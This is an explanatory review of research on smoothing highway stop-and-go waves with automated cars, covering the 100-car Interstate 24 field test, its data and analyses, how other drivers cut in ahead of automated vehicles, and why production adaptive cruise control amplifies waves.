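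A human driver steered every car. The consortium received 702 responses to its call for drivers, cleared 308 people and trained 170 of them in person, which was enough to keep up to 100 cars on the road at once. Between about 6:30 and 9:30 each morning, the drivers left a converted office in Antioch and drove loops on the highway until traffic thinned out.

Two thirds of the drivers drove a route of 7.2 miles each way in lane 2 or 3. The others drove in lane 4, the rightmost lane, on a 6.6-mile route further southeast. No route used lane 1, the leftmost lane. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test* (2024) describes how the organisers checked the routes beforehand by simulating automated cars on them in several scenarios.

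Morning traffic is heavy only westbound, towards Nashville, so the policy was meant to control the cars only on that side. If half of the 67 cars on the longer route were heading west at any moment, they were about 700 metres apart in each of the two lanes they used. Slow westbound traffic would have kept more of them on that side and brought them closer together. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give an expected penetration rate of 1% to 3%, or one automated car for every 30 to 100 human drivers. The team chose the policy using simulations that assumed 4%.

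### How the speed planner worked

The speed planner had to estimate current traffic from INRIX speeds that were about three minutes old. Lee and colleagues cite research that found delays of three to five minutes and sometimes up to ten. Wang and colleagues, who designed the planner, describe how it turned these data into target speeds once a minute or so:

1. A neural network predicted where congestion would begin three minutes later. Its inputs were the last six minutes of INRIX speeds and the time of day, and the team had trained it on morning data from January 2020 to October 2022.
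2. The planner corrected this prediction with reports from the test cars. Each car sent its speed and position to the server every second, and the planner used the reports from the previous minute. INRIX averages over all lanes, whereas the corrected estimate distinguished between them.
3. It then replaced the speed at each point with an average over the road ahead. If traffic moves at 30 m/s for the next 500 metres and at 10 m/s for the 500 metres after that, a simple average over the kilometre gives a target of 20 m/s, so the car starts to slow before it reaches the wave.
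4. If the planner found a standing bottleneck, it added a buffer upstream, a stretch with lower target speeds that delayed cars on their way to the queue.

A separate policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, chose the target density of traffic in the buffer. Its reward was the throughput of the bottleneck in a mathematical model of the road. The planner therefore aimed both to smooth waves and to meter the flow into a bottleneck.

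On Friday, the planner's target speeds fell gradually between Exits 66 and 62, upstream of the congestion. The standing bottleneck was near Exit 59.

### From the policy to the cruise control

A Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, ran the policy in each car. A custom circuit board connected it to the car's internal data network, which let the computer imitate presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. One press changes the speed setting by 1 mph and holding the button changes it by 5, so lowering the setting from 45 to 38 mph takes one hold and two presses. If the following distance also needed to change, the computer changed it first. Because the computer used the existing controls, the project could return the cars almost unmodified.

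Determining whether a car was heading west was surprisingly difficult. The first version of the software checked whether the car's latitude was rising. In stationary traffic, small GPS errors made the latitude appear to fall, so the software classified the car as eastbound. The final version compared the car's position with a map of the westbound road and used the majority result of the ten most recent comparisons.

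### Five mornings

The team changed the software overnight. On most days, a small group of cars tested the version planned for the next morning while the rest of the fleet ran the current one. Lee and colleagues write that the system's modular design let them choose a controller based on tests that had ended less than 24 hours earlier.

| Day | Main fleet | Small test group | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
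| Monday 14 | More than 80 Nissans on ordinary ACC | 5 cars with the policy | Planner sent default values or nothing; slow response from the ACC; unreliable direction check; speed setting jumped to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars with the policy | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 Nissans with the policy westbound and ordinary ACC elsewhere | 10 cars with the policy in both directions | Software mistook some eastbound stretches for westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
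| Thursday 17 | More than 80 Nissans with the policy, affected by a server fault | 10 cars with a fix for the fault | Server answered slowly or not at all |
| Friday 18 | 97 Nissans with the policy (100 according to Jang and colleagues) | None | None listed |

Thursday's fault came from a database query whose computing load grew exponentially. For Friday, the team ran the query at intervals and stored the result for all cars to read, which made responses more than 100 times faster. Friday was therefore the only morning when the whole fleet drove with a planner that worked throughout.

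The conditions in the table also affect the choice of a baseline. Jang and colleagues treat Tuesday as the day without automated cars, although their schedule lists eight test cars with the policy. Eight cars would hardly have changed traffic on the whole road, but the weather could have. Wang and colleagues use Monday as their human baseline, but that day more than 80 Nissans were driving with ordinary ACC, which can itself amplify waves.

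### When drivers used the policy

Drivers could switch the system on and off, and Wang and colleagues plotted when each one used it on Friday. Most followed the instructions and used it westbound, especially in congestion. One driver never switched it on. Another used it in congestion and took over in free-flowing traffic, and a third preferred the opposite. Drivers also tended to take over when traffic restarted from a full stop, an important moment in a stop-and-go wave.

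Even with the system on, the cars followed the planner only loosely. The speed that the policy requested had a correlation of 0.5604 with the planner's target speed and 0.5659 with the raw INRIX speed. This difference is too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the policy tended to match the surrounding traffic more than the plan, particularly because the planner calculated its targets from INRIX speeds. Many requests differed from the plan, partly because the software clipped each one to stay near the car's own recent speed.

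Wang and colleagues add that drivers may feel uncomfortable when the recommended speed differs greatly from the speed of nearby cars, even if following it would help traffic as a whole.

### Recording every vehicle

The team measured the effect on other drivers with I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 high-resolution cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of the highway. The Tennessee Department of Transportation and Vanderbilt University completed it in October 2022, a month before the test. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) notes that no other site in the United States recorded the detailed path of every vehicle over several miles, although projects in Germany and Japan had the same aim. According to *Control of multi-agent systems*, more than 150,000 vehicles a day pass the cameras.

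Software finds the vehicles in the video and joins their positions into trajectories. Between 6 and 10 each morning, the system produced about 600,000 trajectories, or 3 million over the week. Most are fragments, because bridges block the view and the software often loses a vehicle between two cameras. The average trajectory covers 311 metres and lasts 18 seconds. At that length, a car that drove the full 4.2 miles would appear as about 22 trajectories, so each morning's 600,000 trajectories amount to roughly 28,000 complete trips.

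The data contain more than 1.3 billion recorded positions, about 1% of them from the automated cars. That percentage covers both directions and all four hours, so the automated share of westbound traffic at the peak was probably higher.

The cameras cannot measure fuel use, so Jang and colleagues estimated it from each vehicle's speed and acceleration and the road gradient, using models for six vehicle types. Any change in estimated fuel use therefore comes from a change in how the vehicles moved, and is not separate evidence of smoothing. On flat roads, the models' estimates are within 4% of those from a detailed vehicle simulator.

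### Comparing traffic by distance

The main obstacle was that no one could observe how traffic would have moved on the same mornings without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies too much from day to day.

They therefore compared vehicles within the same traffic. Any smoothing should be strongest just behind an automated car and fade with distance, so they calculated each vehicle's distance to the nearest automated car ahead that had its policy switched on. They used data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. and grouped the vehicles by distance in 50-metre intervals.

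Vehicles close behind an automated car drove more slowly, varied less in speed and burned less fuel per second than those farther back. The average and standard deviation of both speed and fuel use rose steadily with distance from the automated car.

Jang and colleagues also compared speeds and accelerations together. On a plot of acceleration against speed, stop-and-go driving spreads the points widely, while steady driving keeps them close together. They took one position in every thousand from Friday between 7 and 8 a.m. and looked at those with speeds below 23 m/s. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the points and measured its spread by the determinant of its variance matrix, which for two quantities equals

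variance of speed × variance of acceleration × (1 − correlation²)

The result was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an automated car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind one. But the measure combines the variances of speed and acceleration, which are both squared quantities. If speed and acceleration contributed equally to the reduction and their correlation stayed the same, the standard deviation of each was only about 8% lower close behind an automated car.

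### Other explanations for the pattern

Drivers of the automated cars engaged the policy mostly in congested sections, so vehicles close behind an engaged car were more likely to be in congestion than vehicles further away, regardless of the policy's effect.

This alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose traffic moves at either 10 or 30 m/s, roughly the two speeds where Tuesday's data clustered. If 20% of the vehicles near an automated car are moving at the higher speed, the average speed is 14 m/s and the standard deviation is 8 m/s. If 40% of the vehicles further away are, the average is 18 m/s and the standard deviation is 9.8 m/s. Speed and its variation both rise with distance in this example, even though no car has smoothed the traffic. The 23 m/s limit in the speed–acceleration comparison removes most of this effect, so that comparison is stronger than the one based on speed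 alone. However, it covers only one hour, and the slow group still includes both steady congestion and waves.

Jang and colleagues instead attribute the lower speeds to the gaps that the automated cars open to absorb waves. If this is the main reason, smoothing the traffic also increased travel time somewhat. The distance comparison cannot separate the effect of these gaps from the effect of where drivers engaged the policy.

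Lower speed also complicates the fuel result, because Jang and colleagues plotted fuel use per second. Slow vehicles generally burn less fuel per second but also cover less distance. A car that burns 10% less per second while driving 10% more slowly uses the same amount of fuel per mile. The saving per mile, which matters to drivers, would therefore be smaller than the plotted difference wherever traffic behind the automated cars was slower.

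The large number of observations does not remove these problems. Each 50-metre group contains more than 2.5 million data points, but the system records each vehicle about 24 times a second, and many neighbouring vehicles pass through the same few waves. The three mornings therefore provide far fewer independent tests than data points. On one of those mornings, Thursday, the planner was also slow or unresponsive.

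A useful check would be to repeat the distance comparison for Monday, when more than 80 of the Nissans drove with ordinary ACC. If traffic behind those cars was also slower and steadier than traffic further away, the cause would be where the fleet drove, or ACC itself, rather than the learned policy.

Despite their own warning, Jang and colleagues compared days as additional evidence. On Tuesday, speeds formed two distinct clusters, at about 10 and 30 m/s, which they interpret as the slow and fast parts of stop-and-go waves. On Friday the clusters were much less distinct, and the area containing 99% of the points on the speed–acceleration plot was smaller. They acknowledge that Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the data. They also contradict themselves about the speed distributions, writing in the text that speed varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but in the caption of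 Friday's chart that the standard deviation tended to be higher.

The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and say that further analysis could lead them to reconsider their first conclusions. They also point out that the different measures agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Speed variation, the speed–acceleration spread and estimated fuel use all come from the same trajectories, so a bias in those trajectories would affect all three.

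### Did more cars get through?

Wang and colleagues examined throughput by dividing the road into 100-metre sections and the mornings into one-minute periods. They calculated density and throughput for each combination and plotted the results separately for each day and penetration rate. They do not report a percentage gain from the highway test. Congestion had often begun before the automated cars entered the road, and they write that significant improvements were difficult because traffic was close to saturation.

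The capacity drop makes this plausible. To restore the full outflow after a breakdown, the automated cars would have to hold back enough traffic for the queue to clear, which is much harder than preventing the queue. A fleet that starts after the breakdown can still smooth traffic in the queue without shortening it.

The 5% throughput gain in the same paper's summary comes from a simulation with 4% automated cars. Wang and colleagues give the simulated fuel saving as 34%, which is wrong, because total consumption fell from 163.57 to 137.73 gallons, a reduction of 15.8%.

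Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician at Temple University and one of the project's leaders, said in the university's account at the time that the vehicles "will not eliminate congestion" but would make driving steadier and significantly reduce fuel use for all vehicles on the road.

### The 15–20% saving

Berkeley's AI research laboratory reported energy savings of 15% to 20% from the field test in a post on 25 March 2025. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the post, describes these as savings "around the controlled vehicles", so they do not apply to the whole highway. If a quarter of the traffic were close enough to an automated car to save that much, the road as a whole would save about 4% to 5%.

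The highway figure is also easy to confuse with the simulated gains of the acceleration policy in replayed drives with many waves, because the numbers are similar. The simulated gains apply to the whole line of vehicles, while the highway figure covers only those near an automated car, and the highway test used a different policy. To the extent that the highway figure comes from comparing vehicles near an automated car with those farther away, it has the same weaknesses as that comparison, including the effect of where drivers engaged the policy.

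According to the same summary, the test reduced overall congestion. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a reduction in total delay or a gain in throughput on the highway, so their field results do not support this broader claim.

### One Toyota with a hand-written controller

One of the cars provided a more direct test. On Wednesday, between 8:10 and 8:50 a.m., this Toyota RAV4 drove 9.33 km west in lane 3. Hayat and colleagues had designed its controller from a mathematical model of traffic, without machine learning, and the controller commanded the car's acceleration directly.

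The controller calculates three accelerations at every moment and applies the lowest:

- The safety acceleration keeps the car below the highest speed at which it could still stop if the leader braked as hard as possible.
- The target acceleration steers the car towards the speed at which traffic would flow without waves.
- The anticipation acceleration responds to a braking leader as gently as possible. It is the mildest braking that would still keep a safe distance if the leader continued to slow at its present rate until it stopped.

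The safe speed follows from stopping distances. If h is the gap, s₀ the distance that must remain between the cars, b the automated car's strongest braking and b_L the leader's, then

v_safe = √(2b × (h − s₀ + v_lead² / (2b_L)))

The last term is the leader's stopping distance. Suppose both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the leader drives at 10 m/s, the gap is 30 metres and 5 metres must remain. The leader needs 10 metres to stop, so the automated car has 35 metres in which to stop and can safely drive at up to 18.7 m/s.

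The controller could take its target speed from the speed planner or from its own measurements. When it used its own measurements, it averaged the speed of the car ahead over about the duration of one stop-and-go wave and added a catch-up term when the gap grew too long. This resembles the PI controller from the ring experiment, though that controller averaged the automated car's own past speed.

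On the highway, unlike on a ring, the radar sometimes lost the car ahead on hills and curves or when that car was out of range. If the controller had kept the last measured speed as its target, it could have driven too slowly, fallen further behind and never detected the car again. The team therefore let the assumed gap grow gradually until the radar detected a car.

The system could engage only above 20 mph, and a close cut-in or very hard braking by the vehicle ahead could switch it off. If it switched off in traffic likely to stay below 20 mph, the driver followed the controller's commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat read them from a computer.

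Hayat and colleagues analysed one wave as it passed the automated car. They compared the speeds of vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead, which the car could not have affected, with those of vehicles up to 400 metres behind. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² ahead and 9.4 m²/s² behind, or 52% lower. The standard deviation was 31% lower, at 3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s. For a time the car drove at a steady speed while the cars ahead stopped and started. It then caught up with the slow core of the wave and had to slow down too.

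The size of the effect depends on which vehicles they compared:

| Vehicles behind the car, up to | Compared with 1,400 m ahead | Compared with 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

Each row includes all the vehicles from the rows above it, so the table understates how quickly the effect faded with distance. If every 200-metre stretch contributed equally to the data and had the same average speed, the speed variance between 600 and 800 metres behind the car was about 18 m²/s², almost as high as ahead of it. Hayat and colleagues also observed that oscillations returned after about 600 metres.

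At 10 m/s, the simulated Interstate 24 drivers take up about 19 metres of road each, so about 31 of them fit in 600 metres. This is consistent with the earlier theoretical estimate by Cui and colleagues that one automated car can keep 20 to 40 vehicles moving steadily. It also suggests that the spacing in the 100-car test was reasonable, because cars about 700 metres apart in a lane would influence most of its traffic if the learned policy worked over a similar distance.

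This result is stronger than the fleet-wide comparison in one respect, because the vehicles ahead of and behind the automated car met the same wave in the same lane. Hayat and colleagues also plotted lane 1, which had no automated cars, and the wave there passed through the whole region without weakening. They chose lane 1 because the automated car might have influenced traffic in the lane next to it.

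This result comes from one car in one wave on one morning. More than 80 Nissans were running the learned policy westbound at the time, and some may have been among the vehicles ahead of or behind the Toyota. The paper reports variance only for the Toyota's lane, so the comparison with lane 1 is visual. The result also cannot show that hand-written control works better than reinforcement learning, because the Toyota's controller could measure the gap and set the acceleration directly, while the learned policy on the Nissans could do neither.

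## How surrounding drivers respond to a car that leaves a gap

A car that damps waves needs a longer and more variable gap than a human driver keeps, and on a multi-lane road other drivers can move into that gap. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) notes that lane changes are well-documented triggers and amplifiers of traffic waves. Drivers can also overtake the automated car when it is slower, or drive differently because they know it is automated.

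### From a gap to a braking wave

When an RL vehicle lets its leader pull away, a driver in the next lane can move into the space, leaving the RL vehicle with a gap much shorter than its target. The RL vehicle brakes to restore the gap, the driver behind brakes too, and a new disturbance travels back through the line.

Suppose an RL vehicle using the acceleration policy of Lichtlé and colleagues drives at 10 m/s, and another car enters 7.6 metres ahead at the same speed. The policy's failsafe treats any gap up to 14 metres as unsafe at these speeds, so the RL vehicle brakes at 3 m/s². This threshold shrinks as the vehicle slows, and the braking ends after about a third of a second, when the vehicle has lost about 1 m/s. If it then stays 1 m/s slower than its new leader to rebuild a 30-metre gap, it needs about 22 seconds. That is half of a 44-second oscillation, which is close to the roughly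 40-second oscillations that the simulated Interstate 24 drivers amplify most strongly at this speed.

The entering car's speed matters as much as the gap. If that car drives 1.9 m/s faster than the RL vehicle, the minimum gap is only 2.5 metres and the failsafe does not act.

A cut-in can also invalidate a safety guarantee. Hayat and colleagues' guarantee for their Toyota's controller holds only if no other car makes an unsafe lane change.

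### Cut-ins on real roads

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched recordings from Waymo's automated cars for drivers who moved in front of another vehicle. They used 25,906 clips of 9.1 seconds each, from highways and main roads in several US cities. They measured the gap between the rear of the entering car and the front of the car behind it.

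| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage of the entering car | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median speed lost by the car behind within 2 s | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

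Drivers who cut in left the Waymo car about 2 metres less room. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). But very short gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo car.

Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to give way. But a larger difference here means the entering car pulls away faster. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the gap was not closing when the other car entered. A driver who is pulling away can safely leave a shorter gap, so part of the 2-metre difference may reflect speed rather than drivers exploiting the Waymo car. The comparison at similar speeds does not rule this out, because it matched the speed of the car behind and not the difference in speed between the two cars.

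It is unclear from the counts whether automated cars attract more cut-ins, because each clip contains one Waymo car but can contain many human-driven ones. Human drivers would face more cut-ins in total even if each car's risk were the same. The clips total about 65 hours. If they are typical of the Waymo car's driving, another vehicle cuts in front of it once every five to six minutes on average.

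Drivers also change lanes often where every car is human-driven. *Safe and Efficient Automated Freeway Traffic Control* (Coifman and Liu, 2025) reuses NGSIM camera recordings of Interstate 80, in which five cars entered a single group of 15 over about 550 metres during congestion.

### How much of the smoothing survives

When other cars could cut in, Lichtlé and colleagues' policy kept about five sixths of its average gain on the replayed Interstate 24 drives at a 4% penetration rate. It lost more on the two drives where it had helped most, so cut-ins seem to do the most harm where traffic is least smooth.

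The policy handled cut-ins although its training had included none. The test was mild in some respects, though, because the simulator placed each entering car at a safe distance and so left out dangerous cut-ins. The simulator also had no second lane and inserted entering cars directly into the traffic, so it could not show what happened to the traffic they left.

*A rigorous multi-population multi-lane hybrid traffic model and its mean-field limit* (2022) simulates several lanes on a circular road. Its drivers change lanes if the move is safe, they could accelerate harder in the new lane, and enough time has passed since their last change. Automated cars still smoothed traffic waves when the researchers varied these settings.

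Lane changes therefore seem to disrupt damping less than they disrupted metering in the simulated bottleneck of Vinitsky and colleagues. Drivers gain by getting around a metering car because it has to hold them back, while a damping car only has to make the drivers who stay behind it slow down more gently.

### Cars that ask before they enter

Coifman and Liu avoid uninvited cut-ins altogether by assuming that cars communicate. Their controller uses a formula rather than reinforcement learning. Every car ahead reports its position and speed, and the controller predicts the leader's path by assuming that speed changes travel backwards at 15 mph (24 km/h). It then chooses the highest constant speed that will not bring the car too close to its leader, and repeats the calculation every second.

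An earlier phase of the work used one such car. In the second phase, Coifman and Liu put 15 in a row behind recorded human drivers, with information from 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) ahead. In one case the recorded drivers met a severe stop wave, but none of the automated cars dropped below 9 mph. The first car's speed varied noticeably, but the fifteenth drove at a nearly constant speed for almost a minute. Fifteen automated cars in a row are a much easier case than one automated car in 25.

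They then let another car join the lane in front of the first automated car. Coifman and Liu point out that a car entering a congested lane delays every car behind it by one headway, and in a tightly spaced, steady line it can enter only by making the cars behind slow down. The entering car therefore has to be automated, send a request and wait until the wave has passed. When the leader speeds up again, the car behind keeps its old speed until the gap is long enough. In one case this took 65 seconds from the request.

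In the first version, the car behind jumped to its new leader's speed after the merge, in one case accelerating at almost 12 mph per second (5.4 m/s²), which a typical car cannot do. Coifman and Liu solved this by limiting acceleration to 1 mph per second. In one example, a speed change that had taken one second took about ten with the limit.

The method assumes that other cars stay out of a gap opened to absorb a traffic wave, which would be hard to guarantee while people still drive most cars.

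### A slow car as a moving bottleneck

Drivers who do not cut in may overtake instead. A car that drives more slowly than the traffic around it blocks its lane, so drivers behind it have to change lanes to pass. Traffic researchers call such a car a moving bottleneck.

The standard model couples an equation for the traffic with one for the slow car. The first treats traffic as a fluid with density ρ at position x and time t:

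∂ρ/∂t + ∂f(ρ)/∂x = 0

Here f(ρ) is the flow, and the equation means that density on a stretch rises only when more cars enter than leave. Wang, Zinat Matin and Delle Monache (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Speed Controllers in Mixed Autonomy Condition*, set the speed of traffic to V_max × (1 − ρ/ρ_max), which turns the fundamental diagram into a parabola. The second equation gives the position y of the slow car:

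dy/dt = the smaller of V and the speed of traffic just ahead

V is the speed that the controller requests. A third condition limits how many cars can overtake:

f(ρ) − (dy/dt) × ρ ≤ F, at the position of the slow car

The left side is the rate at which other cars pass the slow one. F is the most that the open lanes allow. It depends on α, the share of the road that remains open, which *A Continuification Approach to CAV Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) calculates from the number of blocked lanes. Giving the open lanes their own smaller parabola and finding the highest possible overtaking rate yields

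F = α × ρ_max × (V_max − V)² / (4 × V_max)

A three-lane road with a free speed of 100 km/h and a jam density of 240 vehicles per kilometre has a capacity of 6,000 vehicles per hour. If a car driving at 40 km/h blocks one lane, α is 2/3 and at most 1,440 vehicles per hour can overtake it. If traffic then arrives at 70 vehicles per kilometre, a flow of about 4,960 per hour, 2,160 vehicles per hour would have to overtake the car to maintain that flow. Because that exceeds the limit, traffic splits into a dense stretch behind the slow car, with 114 vehicles per kilometre at 53 km/h, and a sparse one ahead, with 30 vehicles per kilometre at 87 km/h.

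The flow ahead of the slow car drops to about 2,660 vehicles per hour, just over half the arriving flow. This can help a jam further ahead shrink, because fewer cars join it. But the dense stretch of traffic behind the slow car grows by about 275 metres every minute.

According to Hayat and colleagues, the speed planner in the 100-car test used the same idea to create a buffer, with the controlled car as the moving bottleneck.

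### Training a speed controller on the moving bottleneck

Wang and colleagues trained one automated car on the coupled equations, with proximal policy optimisation. The policy receives the density along the whole road and chooses V. Its reward at each moment is

w₁ × lowest flow anywhere on the road + w₂ × the car's own speed − w₃ × total variation of speed

The total variation adds up every rise and fall in speed along the road, so it is zero when all traffic drives at one speed. The next table shows the changes in a simulation with stop-and-go waves, compared with the same traffic without control.

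| Weights w₁, w₂, w₃ | Average flow | Automated car's speed | Average speed of traffic | Speed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | +16% | −26% | +18% | −65% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | +18% | −19% | +26% | −52% |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | +14% | −37% | +12% | −74% |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | −10% | −10% | −26% | −22% |

In the first three rows, the automated car drove more slowly and traffic as a whole moved faster. Wang and colleagues write that speed deviation fell by 35%, but in the results for the first set of weights it fell *to* 35% of its original value, a 65% reduction.

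The policy in the last row was rewarded almost entirely for flow, yet it produced less flow than no control. A likely reason is that the reward counts the lowest flow anywhere on the road. To dissolve a jam, the car has to create a sparse stretch ahead of itself, where flow is low, and the reward penalizes this. The third set of weights gave the steadiest traffic but slowed the automated car the most.

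The simulation makes the task easier than it would be on a road. It provides the density everywhere, which no car can measure. Speed in this model depends only on density, so small disturbances never grow into waves as they do behind real drivers. The model also has no individual cars, so no driver can cut in.

### How people drive near automated cars

All these simulations assume that people drive the same way whether or not the car in front is automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) notes that research on this question has focused on car-following, with little work on lane changes.

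The evidence on how people follow automated cars is fairly favourable. In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang used Waymo data and found that people drove more steadily behind an automated car, with no change in safety. They attribute this mainly to the automated car's steadier speed, which its follower copies. In the much larger dataset of Lyu and colleagues, people also followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, which leaves them less time to react.

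Other evidence suggests that people take more risks around automated cars. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a field test in the Netherlands in which 18 drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of a car that only appeared to drive itself than in front of an ordinary car. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) describes a web-based experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style felt more anxious around automated cars than around human-driven ones and were more likely to choose aggressive manoeuvres. This second study relied on questionnaires, though, and people may drive differently from how they answer.

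Drivers could be reacting to how a car looks or to how it moves. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* separates the two in a driving simulator, where participants followed cars that looked automated or ordinary and drove in either style. The distinction matters for wave damping. A Waymo car is easy to recognise by its sensors, but a production car with a small computer that operates its cruise control looks like any other, so drivers around it can respond only to its gap and speed.

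Benjamin Seibold, one of the leaders of the Interstate 24 project, is now a guest researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Mathematics in Germany. According to idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), a September press release, the team is using the institute's RODOS driving simulator to study how human driving, automation and traffic flow interact. It wants to find out how assistance systems, automated vehicles and drivers can prevent jams that have no visible cause. The work builds on the earlier finding that, under certain conditions, a single controlled vehicle can damp a wave.

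### If drivers learn that the car always yields

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models drivers who exploit cautious automated cars. Each driver weighs the speed gained by cutting in against the effort and the risk of a collision, knowing that an automated car will brake and assuming that a human will not. The driver therefore accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but needs about 23 metres in front of a human.

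Song then treats each forced cut-in as if it added extra cars to the road. The extra density is proportional to

share of human drivers × share of automated cars × share of gaps between 10 and 30 metres

At 30 vehicles per kilometre, about 36% of gaps fall in this range under Song's assumptions. The product of the shares of automated cars and human drivers is largest when half the cars are automated, because there are then many automated cars and many human drivers to take advantage of them. With half the cars automated, capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles per hour. Capacity was lowest when about 45% of cars were automated and exceeded the level for human drivers only above 85%.

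For small fleets the predicted loss is minor. At a 4% share, the product of the shares is 0.04 instead of 0.25, which suggests a capacity loss of about 1%. The loss also depends on how long each cut-in disturbs traffic. Song assumes 20 seconds, and the loss ranges from about 1% for 5 seconds to 9% for 25 seconds.

The Waymo recordings suggest that Song's model exaggerates the difference between automated and human-driven cars. Real drivers left human drivers a median gap of 9.6 metres, less than half the 23 metres that the driver in the model requires. The gaps they left for the two kinds of car differed by 2 metres, compared with 11 in the model. Song proposes that automated cars follow more closely where many drivers change lanes and occasionally refuse to let someone in. A wave-damping car that did so would give up the space it needs to absorb the next wave.

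### Do small gaps keep other drivers out?

A car that keeps a modest gap and drives at close to its neighbours' speed may give other drivers little reason to cut in. The Interstate 24 policy drove roughly this way because its gap and speed settings were limited.

A rough calculation supports the reply for small waves. At 10 m/s, a simulated Interstate 24 driver already has a gap of 14.4 metres. To gain by changing lanes, this driver needs at least as much space ahead in the new lane, plus 5 metres for the car and perhaps 7.6 metres behind it, the typical gap in front of a Waymo car. The total is 27 metres. A car that halves a speed swing of 3 m/s needs an average gap of about 24 metres, slightly too short to be attractive. But the gap widens to about 33 metres in each cycle, which makes cutting in worthwhile for a few seconds. The 50-metre gaps that Jiang and colleagues' policy learned to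 keep would be attractive nearly all the time.

Short gaps also absorb less of a wave, and they do not keep out drivers who have to change lanes, for example to reach an exit. The five cars that entered the group on Interstate 80 merged between human drivers, who were not leaving space to absorb a wave.

The I-24 MOTION cameras recorded the traffic around the 100-car fleet, so researchers could test how surrounding drivers respond to the gap. They would need to compare how often drivers cut in ahead of cars with the policy switched on and ahead of ordinary cars in the same lane at the same speed.

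## How automated vehicles can make traffic worse

Other drivers can undo some of an automated car's benefits to traffic, but the car itself can also make traffic worse. The clearest evidence comes from production cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC).

### Production cruise control amplifies waves

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each test car used its adaptive cruise control (ACC) to follow a lead car that drove set speed profiles, such as 30 seconds at 55 mph and then 30 seconds at 49 mph. Satellite receivers tracked the cars over more than 1,200 miles.

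Manufacturers do not publish their ACC software, so Gunter and colleagues fitted a formula to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

Here k₁ is the strength of the car's response to an incorrect gap, k₂ the strength of its response to closing speed, and T the time gap. The full model also includes a sensor delay of up to one second. Without the delay, the string stability condition reduces to

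k₂T + k₁T²/2 ≥ 1

The table gives the left side of this condition, calculated from the fitted values for each car's shortest and longest following settings.

| Car | T, shortest (s) | Sum, shortest | T, longest (s) | Sum, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 | 0.15 | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| C, compact hybrid | 0.91 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 0.34 |
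| D, compact SUV | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 0.34 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.76 | 0.30 |

All seven cars were string unstable at both settings. The sum was less than half the required value for every car, and the sensor delay lowers it further. The cars fall short mainly because they respond weakly to closing speed. Their fitted k₂ values lie between 0.12 and 0.34 per second, whereas a car with a 1.5-second gap and a typical k₁ would need about 0.65 to be string stable.

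Gunter and colleagues then checked the result with real traffic. Seven copies of car A followed a lead car at 50 mph, all on the shortest following setting, and the lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, until the last car fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown grew by about 23% per car, from 6 mph to 25 mph. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of 21 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

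They did not compare ACC with human drivers, and they caution that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. A line of seven identical cars is also an extreme case, since on most roads there would be human drivers between them.

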